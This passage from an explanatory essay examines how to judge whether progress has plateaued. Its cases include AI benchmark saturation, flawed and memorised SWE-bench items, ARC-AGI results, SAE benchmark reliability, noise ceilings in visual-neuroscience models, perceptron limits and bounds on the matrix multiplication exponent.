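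The third case shows how much the result depends on the exponent. By ordinary statistics, a gap of two points on 10,000 questions is nearly five standard errors, so the first system is almost certainly better than the fifth. With an exponent of 0.5, the same gap counts as noise. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of the team's five.

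The team applied the index to 60 text benchmarks for language models, taken mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, nearly half, and very high for 14. A different exponent in the index would have given a different count, so the proportion is approximate.

High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, rising from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old. That trend alone could be due to chance, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the properties together. The effect of size comes partly from the formula. Scores of 0.92 and 0.90 on a test of 400 questions would give an index of 0.95 instead of 0.78, although the gap between the scores is the same.

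Benchmark designers often keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate less, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers suggest that developers gradually adapt to a familiar type of question even without seeing the questions. Secrecy also cannot stop scores from converging when systems have mastered the task. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to last longer than others of a similar age.

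### A flat score caused by faulty tests

Researchers can't tell from a benchmark's results alone why scores have crowded together, so they have to look at what the systems get wrong. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem's description and the code from before it was fixed, and passes if its own fix satisfies automatic tests that it never sees. After large early gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

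OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features that the description didn't include.

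The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them and all the other problems were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score so far. The benchmark has the same fault as the mislabelled bird recordings. Flawed problems don't explain every failure, though, because the engineers found no serious flaw in the other 56 problems they examined.

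Models could also pass flawed problems by remembering the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem, which they could only have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While solving one of them, it wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the tests required.

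Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. Faulty tests held scores down while memorised answers pushed them up, so neither the rise in scores nor its slow pace was good evidence about programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less memorisation.

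### Low scores that did not last

Models did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In May 2025, the benchmark's designers reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people without any training solved each puzzle, which rules out both broken puzzles and a task ceiling as explanations for the low scores.

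The best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, because scores also rose on puzzles that the organisers keep private. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on those puzzles in ARC Prize's public competition went from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

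ARC-AGI-3 followed the same course even faster. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models all scored less than 1%, a clear case of stagnation.

The models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were partly due to how ARC Prize ran them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points to two features of the standard setup, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with only brief notes to help. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the older messages summarised instead of deleted, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any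 change to the model. The score compares a player's efficiency with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score. But ARC Prize later ran its own comparison with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and found an even larger gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100%.

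Most of the progress also appears under the standard setup, where scores rose about eightfold within a few months of July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize now reports both results, because the standard setup tests all models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Tracking progress over time requires keeping to one setup, because a switch partway through would look like a breakthrough.

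A forecaster who concluded from the March 2026 scores that the technique had reached its limit would have been wrong within six months. People had already done well on the games, so better scores were possible, but this didn't show which methods would achieve them or how soon.

### Rising scores that hid a plateau

An older example of the opposite error comes from metric learning. Researchers in this field train a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same thing get similar lists. A search program can then use the lists to find, for example, other photographs of the same species of bird. Between 2016 and 2019, several papers proposed new loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, and often claimed more than twice the accuracy of the old ones.

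In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) compared methods from 2006 to 2019 using the same pretrained network, embedding size and image cropping method for each. They tuned each method's settings on a separate part of the data and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows how often the image ranked most similar to a query image belonged to the same class, on three standard datasets.

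| | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best loss from 2016 to 2019 | 67.7% | 85.5% | 76.2% |

After more than a decade of work, the best new method scored slightly worse than the old one on the bird benchmark and three to four points better on the car and product benchmarks. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend as a relatively flat line.

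Some of the published gains came from using a better network than competitors had. Replacing GoogLeNet with the newer ResNet50 raised the score on birds from 41.1% to 48.7% even before any metric learning. Many authors also copied poor results for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods themselves. Some of these results seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. Most papers also had no separate data for tuning, so their authors chose settings by their test scores, which favors settings that scored well by chance.

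One popular measure was itself misleading because it tends to give high scores on collections with many categories. On the product collection, even untrained networks scored between 73 and 81 out of 100.

Musgrave and colleagues held the network constant, so the plateau they found is in loss functions. Newer networks were giving better results during those years, and researchers credited the loss functions with gains that came largely from elsewhere. A benchmark score measures the whole system, so it can rise for years after the component a field is working on has stopped contributing to the gains.

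### Suspected overfitting that was real progress

Researchers had a similar worry about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. They had tested their models on the same images for almost ten years, so the later models might have improved only on those images, and progress in image recognition generally might have already stopped.

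In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. They collected new photographs from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. They then ran models spanning a decade on the new images. Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

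A drop like this could come from chance, from overfitting to the old images or from a difference in difficulty. Chance was too small an effect, because the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one point. To separate the other two, the team looked at how the drop varied between models. If researchers had gradually overfitted to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and new accuracy followed old accuracy along a straight line:

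ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2%
CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7%

For each point models gained on the old ImageNet test, they gained about 1.1 points on the new one. AlexNet, the model that made neural networks popular for this task in 2012, scored 56.5% on the old images and 44.0% on the new. The best model of 2018 scored 82.9% and 72.2%, improvements of 26.4 and 28.2 points.

The remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels, which supports this explanation.

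The slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 means that later models gained more percentage points on the new images, but not necessarily that they eliminated a larger share of their errors. One model had an error rate of 4.1% on the old test and 10.3% on the new one, while a better model had 1.6% and 4.5%. The better model made roughly 60% fewer errors on both tests, but its lead was 2.5 points on the old test and 5.8 on the new one. A harder test can therefore separate good models that score about the same on an easy one. ImageNet itself eventually left little room for improvement, and Akhtar and colleagues describe most new models as close to its ceiling.

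### The benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers have a shared benchmark. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active |
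| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents are enough to detect a known concept |
| Absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept stays active in special cases |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue |
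| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one category leaves the detection of others intact |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only |

Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active whenever a text mentions a pig, but with absorption, the mammal latent can stay inactive, which reduces the number of active latents. The mammal latent then represents "mammals except pigs", which is confusing to anyone who relies on its label.

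No SAE design is best on every measure. At ordinary levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts in nested dictionaries, came first on five of the eight measures. But it reconstructed activations less well than the TopK and BatchTopK designs, so researchers who judged SAEs by reconstruction would have rejected it.

Whether wider SAEs are better also depends on the measure. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, reconstruction and interpretability generally improved. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs also did worse on SCR. Short training may explain some of the decline, since Karvonen and colleagues trained all widths on the same amount of text. They advise against combining the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

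Some disagreement is natural if the measures test different qualities, but some is noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from the collection, which he had helped to build. He scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, then used the spread to calculate how large a difference between two single scores must be before it is probably real.

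| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The first row is a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

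Next, Chanin compared how different measures ranked the same SAEs. For four SAEs with large differences in design or sparsity, the average rank correlation was 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design, it was only 0.08, so the rankings were practically unrelated. Neither number is precise, because rankings of four items are crude. But researchers usually compare small variations on one design, and this is where the measures agreed least. On several measures, a different variant came first each time the same four were retrained from a new random starting point.

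SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. He also tested SCR on artificial activations whose true features he knew. With 10 latents switched off, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, SAEs that were closer to the true features tended to score lower. A team that followed either measure could conclude that its SAEs had stopped improving when they were getting better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

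Probing is more reliable, but its scores can hit a ceiling. In the artificial experiment, probes with 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE. Yet the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect, so probing could not distinguish a mediocre dictionary from a much better one. Scores on real models are lower, so they are probably further from this ceiling.

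SAEs can also still improve on RAVEL. The SAE in Chanin's audit scored 0.706, while a supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained for the same task reached 0.87. Automated interpretability has a narrower usable range than it appears to. Each test contains ten random passages and four chosen because the latent is active in them, so a judge who called every passage inactive would score about 0.71.

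On real models, the more reliable SAE benchmarks look stagnated rather than saturated, at least for similar designs. Chanin found that only 7 of 34 versions of the measures could distinguish the four Matryoshka variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of probing, with one latent and with five. A series of small improvements to SAEs could therefore go unnoticed on most of the measures. A lack of progress on them is evidence against a large recent gain, but only weak evidence that SAEs have plateaued.

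## Measuring how much could be explained in neuroscience

By repeating measurements, neuroscientists who model the brain can often estimate the best possible score on a test before any model comes close to it. If a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, a model that receives only the picture cannot predict the differences. The noise ceiling is the share of variation that such a model could predict. A low score suggests a poor model if it is well below the ceiling, and noisy recordings if it is close to the ceiling.

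### Separating signal from noise

Suppose researchers show a monkey 1,000 pictures, several times each, and count how many electrical pulses (spikes) a neuron fires after each showing. They calculate how much the count varies between showings of the same picture, then average this variance over all the pictures. The result, σ², estimates the noise. The rest of the total variance depends on the picture, so a model could explain it. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, score models by the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEV):

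FEV = 1 − (mean squared error − σ²) / (total variance − σ²)

A perfect model still has a mean squared error of σ², so its FEV is 1. A model that always predicts the neuron's average response has an error equal to the total variance, so its FEV is 0.

For example, suppose the total variance is 10, the noise variance is 4, and a model explains 3. Its mean squared error is 7, so its FEV is 1 − (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. The model explains 30% of the total variance but 50% of the variance that any model could explain.

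Many studies instead report the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, which has a different ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives this ceiling as the square root of the repeatable share of the variance. In the example, this is √0.6, or 0.77. The model's correlation is about √0.3, or 0.55, which is 71% of the ceiling, whereas the variance it explains is only 50% of the ceiling for that measure.

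The ceiling also depends on how many showings of each picture the researchers average. Averaging ten showings before scoring the model reduces the noise variance from 4 to 0.4 and raises the ceiling for the same neuron from 60% to 94% of the variance.

### The primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes and one of the most closely studied parts of the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that a V1 neuron typically responds to edges or bars of a particular orientation in one small part of the view, called its receptive field. The classic model of a V1 neuron multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a firing rate. For neurons called simple cells, the weights form a few light and dark stripes that fade out at the edges, a pattern called a Gabor filter.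 Complex cells respond to stripes regardless of their exact position, so models of them add up the squared outputs of two such filters.

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) expand on an explanation for these stripes that they had published in *Nature* a year earlier. They trained a program on photographs of natural scenes to learn a dictionary of small patterns, so that it could rebuild any patch by adding up only a few of them. Many of the learned patterns resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. SAEs also balance accurate reconstruction against using few dictionary entries at a time.

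But resemblance is weaker evidence than prediction. More than twenty years later, Cadena and colleagues noted that researchers had still tested sparse coding in V1 only by comparing the patterns with Gabor filters. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* reports a stricter test, in which models of V1 neurons predicted responses much better with filters from sparse coding than with Gabor filters.

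Olshausen and Field were themselves sceptical about how much of V1 anybody understood. In a book chapter that they revised as a journal article in 2005, they argued that most of its function remained unexplained. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides from 2004, derives the number in the title from two estimates:

- **Neurons studied:** Experiments missed 5–10% of neurons because their electrical signals were small, 5–10% because they did not respond to the test pictures, and 50–60% because they rarely fired. Allowing for overlap, he considered 40% a generous estimate of the share that researchers had sampled adequately.
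- **Variance explained:** For those neurons, models explained about 30–40% of the variance in natural conditions.

Multiplying the two gives 12–16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained. The calculation is rough because it counts every neuron outside the sample as completely unexplained, and because a share of total variance does not separate a model's failures from noise. But later evidence supports the worry about sampling. Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* describes a survey of 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, in which fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About a third of the others did not respond reliably to anything the researchers showed the mice.

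### Old models or poor data?

To find out how far better models could go, Cadena's team recorded V1 neurons in two macaques and analysed the 166 with the most repeatable responses. The monkeys saw 1,450 photographs and four artificial textures based on each, for 60 milliseconds at a time. The team ran the same images through VGG-19, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activations at one layer to its responses. They compared this model with a smaller network trained directly on the recordings and with two older kinds of model.

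| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| One filter per neuron | 16.3% |
| Bank of Gabor filters, with terms for complex cells | 45.6% |
| Network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

On average, only 28.5% of the variance was explainable, and the best model explained roughly 15% of the total. That left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained, but without the noise ceiling, one could have blamed the recordings for nearly everything the model missed. The one-filter model's score was a limit of that model, since others did three times as well on the same recordings. Most of the gain came from the Gabor filters, which built on ideas from the 1980s, and deep networks added only six points to that.

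The two networks scored about the same but for different reasons. The VGG-19 model did as well as before when Cadena and colleagues trained with only a fifth of the images. More recordings were therefore unlikely to help it, and its remaining errors probably came from a mismatch between its features and V1's. The network trained on the recordings got substantially worse with fewer images, so more recordings would probably improve it. By this test, the VGG-19 model was near a technique ceiling, while the other network had stalled for lack of data.

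The fitting method mattered too. The team added penalties that kept most of the weights in the VGG-19 model near zero. Without these penalties, the model's score fell from 52% to 33%, well below the Gabor filters. A team that left the penalties out could have concluded that deep networks were a step backwards.

### Bigger networks and the visual system

If networks trained to recognise objects predict neurons well, larger ones might predict them better. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this with more than 600 networks of different sizes, designs and amounts of training. They compared the networks with recordings from V1 and three later areas, ending with the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. For each area, they fitted a linear mapping from a network's activations to the recorded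 responses on 90% of the images and measured the correlation on the rest. They also checked whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do. They divided every score by its maximum possible value, then fitted curves to the results:

behaviour = 1 − 1.4 / *c*^0.06
neural recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 / *c*^0.16

Here *c* is the computing power used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curves give these scores:

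| Operations in training | Behaviour | Neural recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The networks' match to behaviour keeps improving, but their match to neurons levels off just below half of the maximum. Different network designs converged on similar neural scores, and networks that learned without labels also levelled off. Scaling only network size gave an estimated limit of 0.44 on the neural score, and scaling only the training data gave 0.46 or 0.48, depending on the image collection.

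The limit of 1 for behaviour is less certain. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the distance to a perfect score takes about 100,000 times as much computing power. As with the floors of SAE scaling curves, a curve with a lower limit might fit the available points almost as well.

If a model's correlation with a single neuron is at the limit of 0.48, or 48% of its ceiling, the model explains only about 23% of that neuron's explainable variance. The scores already allow for noise, so if the ceilings are correct, the rest is repeatable signal that these networks, with this mapping, did not predict. Gokce and Schrimpf concluded that scaling current designs and datasets would not produce better models of this part of the brain.

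That conclusion left open whether the networks or the mapping caused the plateau. The mapping used only 315 images for V1 and the next area, and 2,560 for the later two areas. Too few recordings could therefore have limited the scores of every network, however large.

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) examined this with eight datasets, including brain scans and electrical recordings from people. They again found that scaling the networks led to a plateau. The plateau also held for 12 networks they had not used to fit the curves. Some of these had trained on more than two billion images, while the networks used to fit the curves had trained on at most 1.4 million.

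But when the team used more recorded responses to fit the mapping, scores kept rising, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase. The fitted curves had limits of about 0.8 for one set of brain scans, above 0.9 for electrode recordings in monkeys and 1.0 for four other datasets. These limits are extrapolations, and a value of exactly 1.0 may mean only that the fit did not identify a ceiling. The rise in scores within the measured range is better evidence that a lack of recordings had limited the models' scores.

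A more flexible mapping, partly shared between individuals, also helped, raising the average score on the electrode recordings from 0.801 to 0.846 of the maximum correlation, or from roughly 64% to 72% of the explainable variance. These recordings come from several visual areas and often combine signals from neighbouring neurons, so the result is not directly comparable with the 52% that Cadena's team reached in V1.

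Gokce and colleagues also trained the networks themselves on neural recordings. They found that scores generally rose with more recordings and showed no sign of levelling off. They take this as evidence that the plateau came from what the networks had learned in their original training and not from their design alone. But the gains were very small. One network's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 with all the data, and two of the three designs hardly benefited.

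Enlarging networks of this kind seems to have plateaued as a way to predict neural responses, but the broader approach of predicting them from trained networks has not, because better mappings and more recordings still help. This seems to conflict with Cadena's finding that more images would not improve the VGG-19 model. The results probably differ because his team's mapping used only a few of the network's features for each neuron, so it needed fewer images to fit.

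### What a noise ceiling leaves out

A noise ceiling applies only to models with a particular input. Olshausen cites an experiment in which the ongoing activity of surrounding neurons accounted for 80% of the variance in a V1 neuron's response. A model that received this activity as well as the picture could predict part of the variation between repeated showings of the same picture, which researchers treat as noise when they estimate the ceiling.

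Repetition also works only if the neuron's behaviour stays the same throughout the experiment, an assumption that *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* states explicitly. If a neuron gradually responds less as the animal tires, the calculation treats this predictable change as noise. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* states that there is no guaranteed way to calculate the ceiling. The way researchers clean their data can also change the estimate. Gokce's team avoided one processing step in a published dataset because it inflated the estimated ceiling.

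Scores also depend on which neurons are included. Cadena's team left out 96 of 262 neurons because less than 15% of their variance was repeatable. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, a more recent study, models V1 in mice and monkeys with small two-layer networks. It excluded all but 14,504 of 29,608 mouse neurons for a similar reason. High scores describe only the neurons that respond reliably to the chosen pictures. The excluded neurons might respond reliably to something else, which is the sampling problem Olshausen raised.

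The choice of pictures can also make a model look better than it is. Classic models predict responses to simple striped patterns reasonably well but do much worse on natural images. Repeating the striped patterns more often would make the ceiling more precise but would not reveal this weakness. Because Cadena's team showed each image briefly, the responses mostly reflected signals travelling forward from the eyes. Longer viewing would bring in more feedback from other brain areas, and their models might predict the resulting responses less well.

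Finally, a model could reach the ceiling without anybody understanding the neuron. *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (2005) treats predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli as the test of such knowledge, but an exact copy of a monkey's visual cortex would pass that test and be as hard to understand as the original. Cadena's team could not identify what their networks had captured that the Gabor filters had missed. The networks' advantage did not depend on a neuron's selectivity for orientation or on whether it was a simple or complex cell.

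*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* made some progress on this with the same 166 neurons. Its model added one well-understood operation, which divides a neuron's response by the activity of other neurons. This closed about half the gap between a simpler model and the best deep networks. The result may explain part of the networks' advantage, which a higher score alone could not do.

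### An equivalent for sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers cannot copy this method directly. A language model that processes the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. All of the variance is repeatable, including the part that Gao and colleagues suspected was like noise, even though that part lacks a recurring pattern. The noise ceiling is therefore 100%, which is little help in estimating what an SAE could achieve, because merely copying the activations would reach it.

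Researchers could instead keep the meaning of a text the same and vary its wording. They might collect ten paraphrases of each sentence and measure how much of the variance in the activations the paraphrases share. If the paraphrases shared 6 of 10 units of variance, the target for an SAE intended to capture meaning could be 6. The ceiling would depend on what the researchers wanted the SAE to explain, because the other 4 units could include information about wording, which predicting the next word requires.

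Tests that use human labels are a closer match. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates a ceiling on model accuracy from how much people disagree about the emotion in the same facial expression. If 60% of people call a face angry and 40% call it disgusted, a model that sees only the face can match at most 60% of their answers. SAE researchers could use the same approach for probing by asking several people to label each text. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a quarter of the labels were wrong in a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If they were right, a perfect judge of grammar would agree with only about 75% of the labels. Repeated labelling could reveal such a ceiling, unless the labellers all made the same mistakes.

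## Limits that are proved or derived, and what they cover

Scaling curves and noise ceilings estimate a limit from measurements, so new measurements can change the estimate. A mathematical proof can establish a limit without measurements. For example, if the bird program only counts how often each note occurs, it has to give the same answer for two species that sing the same notes in a different order, however many recordings it trains on.

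The proof gives the engineers a stronger reason to stop enlarging this program than any experiment could. But it doesn't apply to a program that keeps track of the order. People often repeat the conclusion of such a proof without its conditions, and a limit on one design is then mistaken for a limit on the whole field.

### What one layer of a perceptron cannot do

The perceptron is a neural network from the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

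Exclusive-or is the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 and 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights can solve the task, whatever training method is used.

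Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Their results cover machines with a first layer of fixed detectors, each of which receives some of the pixels in an image, and a single trained unit that adds up the detectors' outputs. To decide whether the number of black pixels is odd, which is exclusive-or for many inputs, such a machine needs at least one detector that receives every pixel. To decide whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that receive more and more pixels as the image grows. The machine therefore cannot do either task by combining observations of small parts of the image.

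A second trained layer removes the obstacle. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A third unit computes exclusive-or by subtracting the second output from the first. Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks of several layers could do this, but they had no good method for training the earlier layers.

Minsky and Papert had no theorem that ruled out such a method. They offered an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Many readers still took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. IISc's *The Perceptron* gives the popular account, in which the critique set off the first "AI winter", a long period of little progress and funding.

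Triple Ampersand (2020) discusses the sociologist Mikel Olazaran's work on the controversy. Olazaran distinguished this official history from the debate among the researchers, who could interpret the proofs in several ways. In his 1996 account, the official reading won because symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit rules and symbols, was becoming the established approach. Its supporters were gaining control of funding and had the authority to declare the question settled.

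Papert, who was not a neutral witness, later mocked the official history as a fairy tale. *One AI or Many?* describes two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, who become rivals in the early 1960s for the money of "Lord DARPA", the US defence research agency. Papert and Minsky play the huntsman whom the jealous sister sends to kill Snow White. Even in this version, the struggle over funding begins years before *Perceptrons*, so the book's theorems cannot have started it. Researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s, using several trained layers.

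### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians proved a limit on the leading technique for matrix multiplication, and AI later helped establish the limit for the task itself. A matrix is a table of numbers. The ordinary method finds each entry of the product of two *n* × *n* matrices by multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, entry by entry, and adding the results. The product has *n*² entries and each takes *n* multiplications, for a total of *n*³.

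For a long time people thought that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices took at least about *n*³ steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. He couldn't find a proof, and eventually discovered a way to do it with seven.

Saving one multiplication matters because Strassen's method also works on blocks. If each large matrix is divided into four blocks, the method needs seven multiplications of matrices half the size, and each of those can use the same method again. Doubling *n* then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as *n*^2.81 (2^2.81 is about 7). The extra additions at each step only quadruple when *n* doubles, so they don't affect the exponent.

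The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of *n*, up to an arbitrarily small margin, at which the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices can grow. It is at least 2 because the product has *n*² entries, and any method has to produce them all.

| Year | Upper limit on ω | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen |
| 1981 | 2.55 | Schönhage |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
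| 2010 | 2.3730 | Stothers |
| 2014 | 2.3728639 | Le Gall |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman, Duan and colleagues |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

Between 1990 and 2014, the best upper bound on the exponent ω fell by less than 0.003. All the records in those years came from applying Strassen's "laser method" to one identity, found by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. The identity computes six small matrix products together with few multiplications, but the products share variables, so they are not independent. The laser method combines very many copies of the identity and sets some variables to zero until the remaining products no longer overlap. The number and size of those products then give a bound on ω.

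Coppersmith and Winograd got a better bound by starting from the square of their identity, which let them merge some of the overlapping products before setting anything to zero. Later researchers used computers to do the same with the 4th, 8th, 16th and 32nd powers. A researcher in 2014 could have wondered whether still higher powers would eventually bring the bound close to 2.

*Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) defined a stronger method that allowed every kind of merging earlier researchers had used, and calculated a value below which it provably could not go. For each starting power, this value also limits what the ordinary method can reach with any higher power. The table gives the results for the version of the identity that held the record.

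| Power of the identity | Exponent reached | Limit for this and all higher powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3935 | 2.3078 |
| 2 | 2.3756 | 2.3349 |
| 4 | 2.3730 | 2.3659 |
| 8 | 2.3729 | 2.3723 |
| 16 | 2.3729 | 2.3725 |

At the 16th power, the exponent reached is within about 0.0004 of the limit, so researchers could tell that the approach had plateaued without computing the 64th power. For a wider class of variants, including other powers and other ways of merging, Ambainis and colleagues could prove only a weaker limit of 2.3078.

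Researchers kept refining the laser method and lowered the exponent below 2.3725, using methods that the narrower theorem does not cover. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the last two records as 2.371339 and 2.371177. All this work lowered the exponent by only 0.0017 from its 2014 value.

### A new method and the true limit

The theorem left open how far an entirely different approach could go. Most people expected the answer to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often said they were extremely confident of this, but he was sceptical because he knew of no strong argument either way.

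In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. It starts from the multiplication of polynomials instead of the Coppersmith–Winograd identity. If two polynomials have *a* coefficients each, their product has 2*a* − 1 coefficients, and its values at 2*a* − 1 points determine all of them. Multiplying the polynomials therefore takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications instead of *a*².

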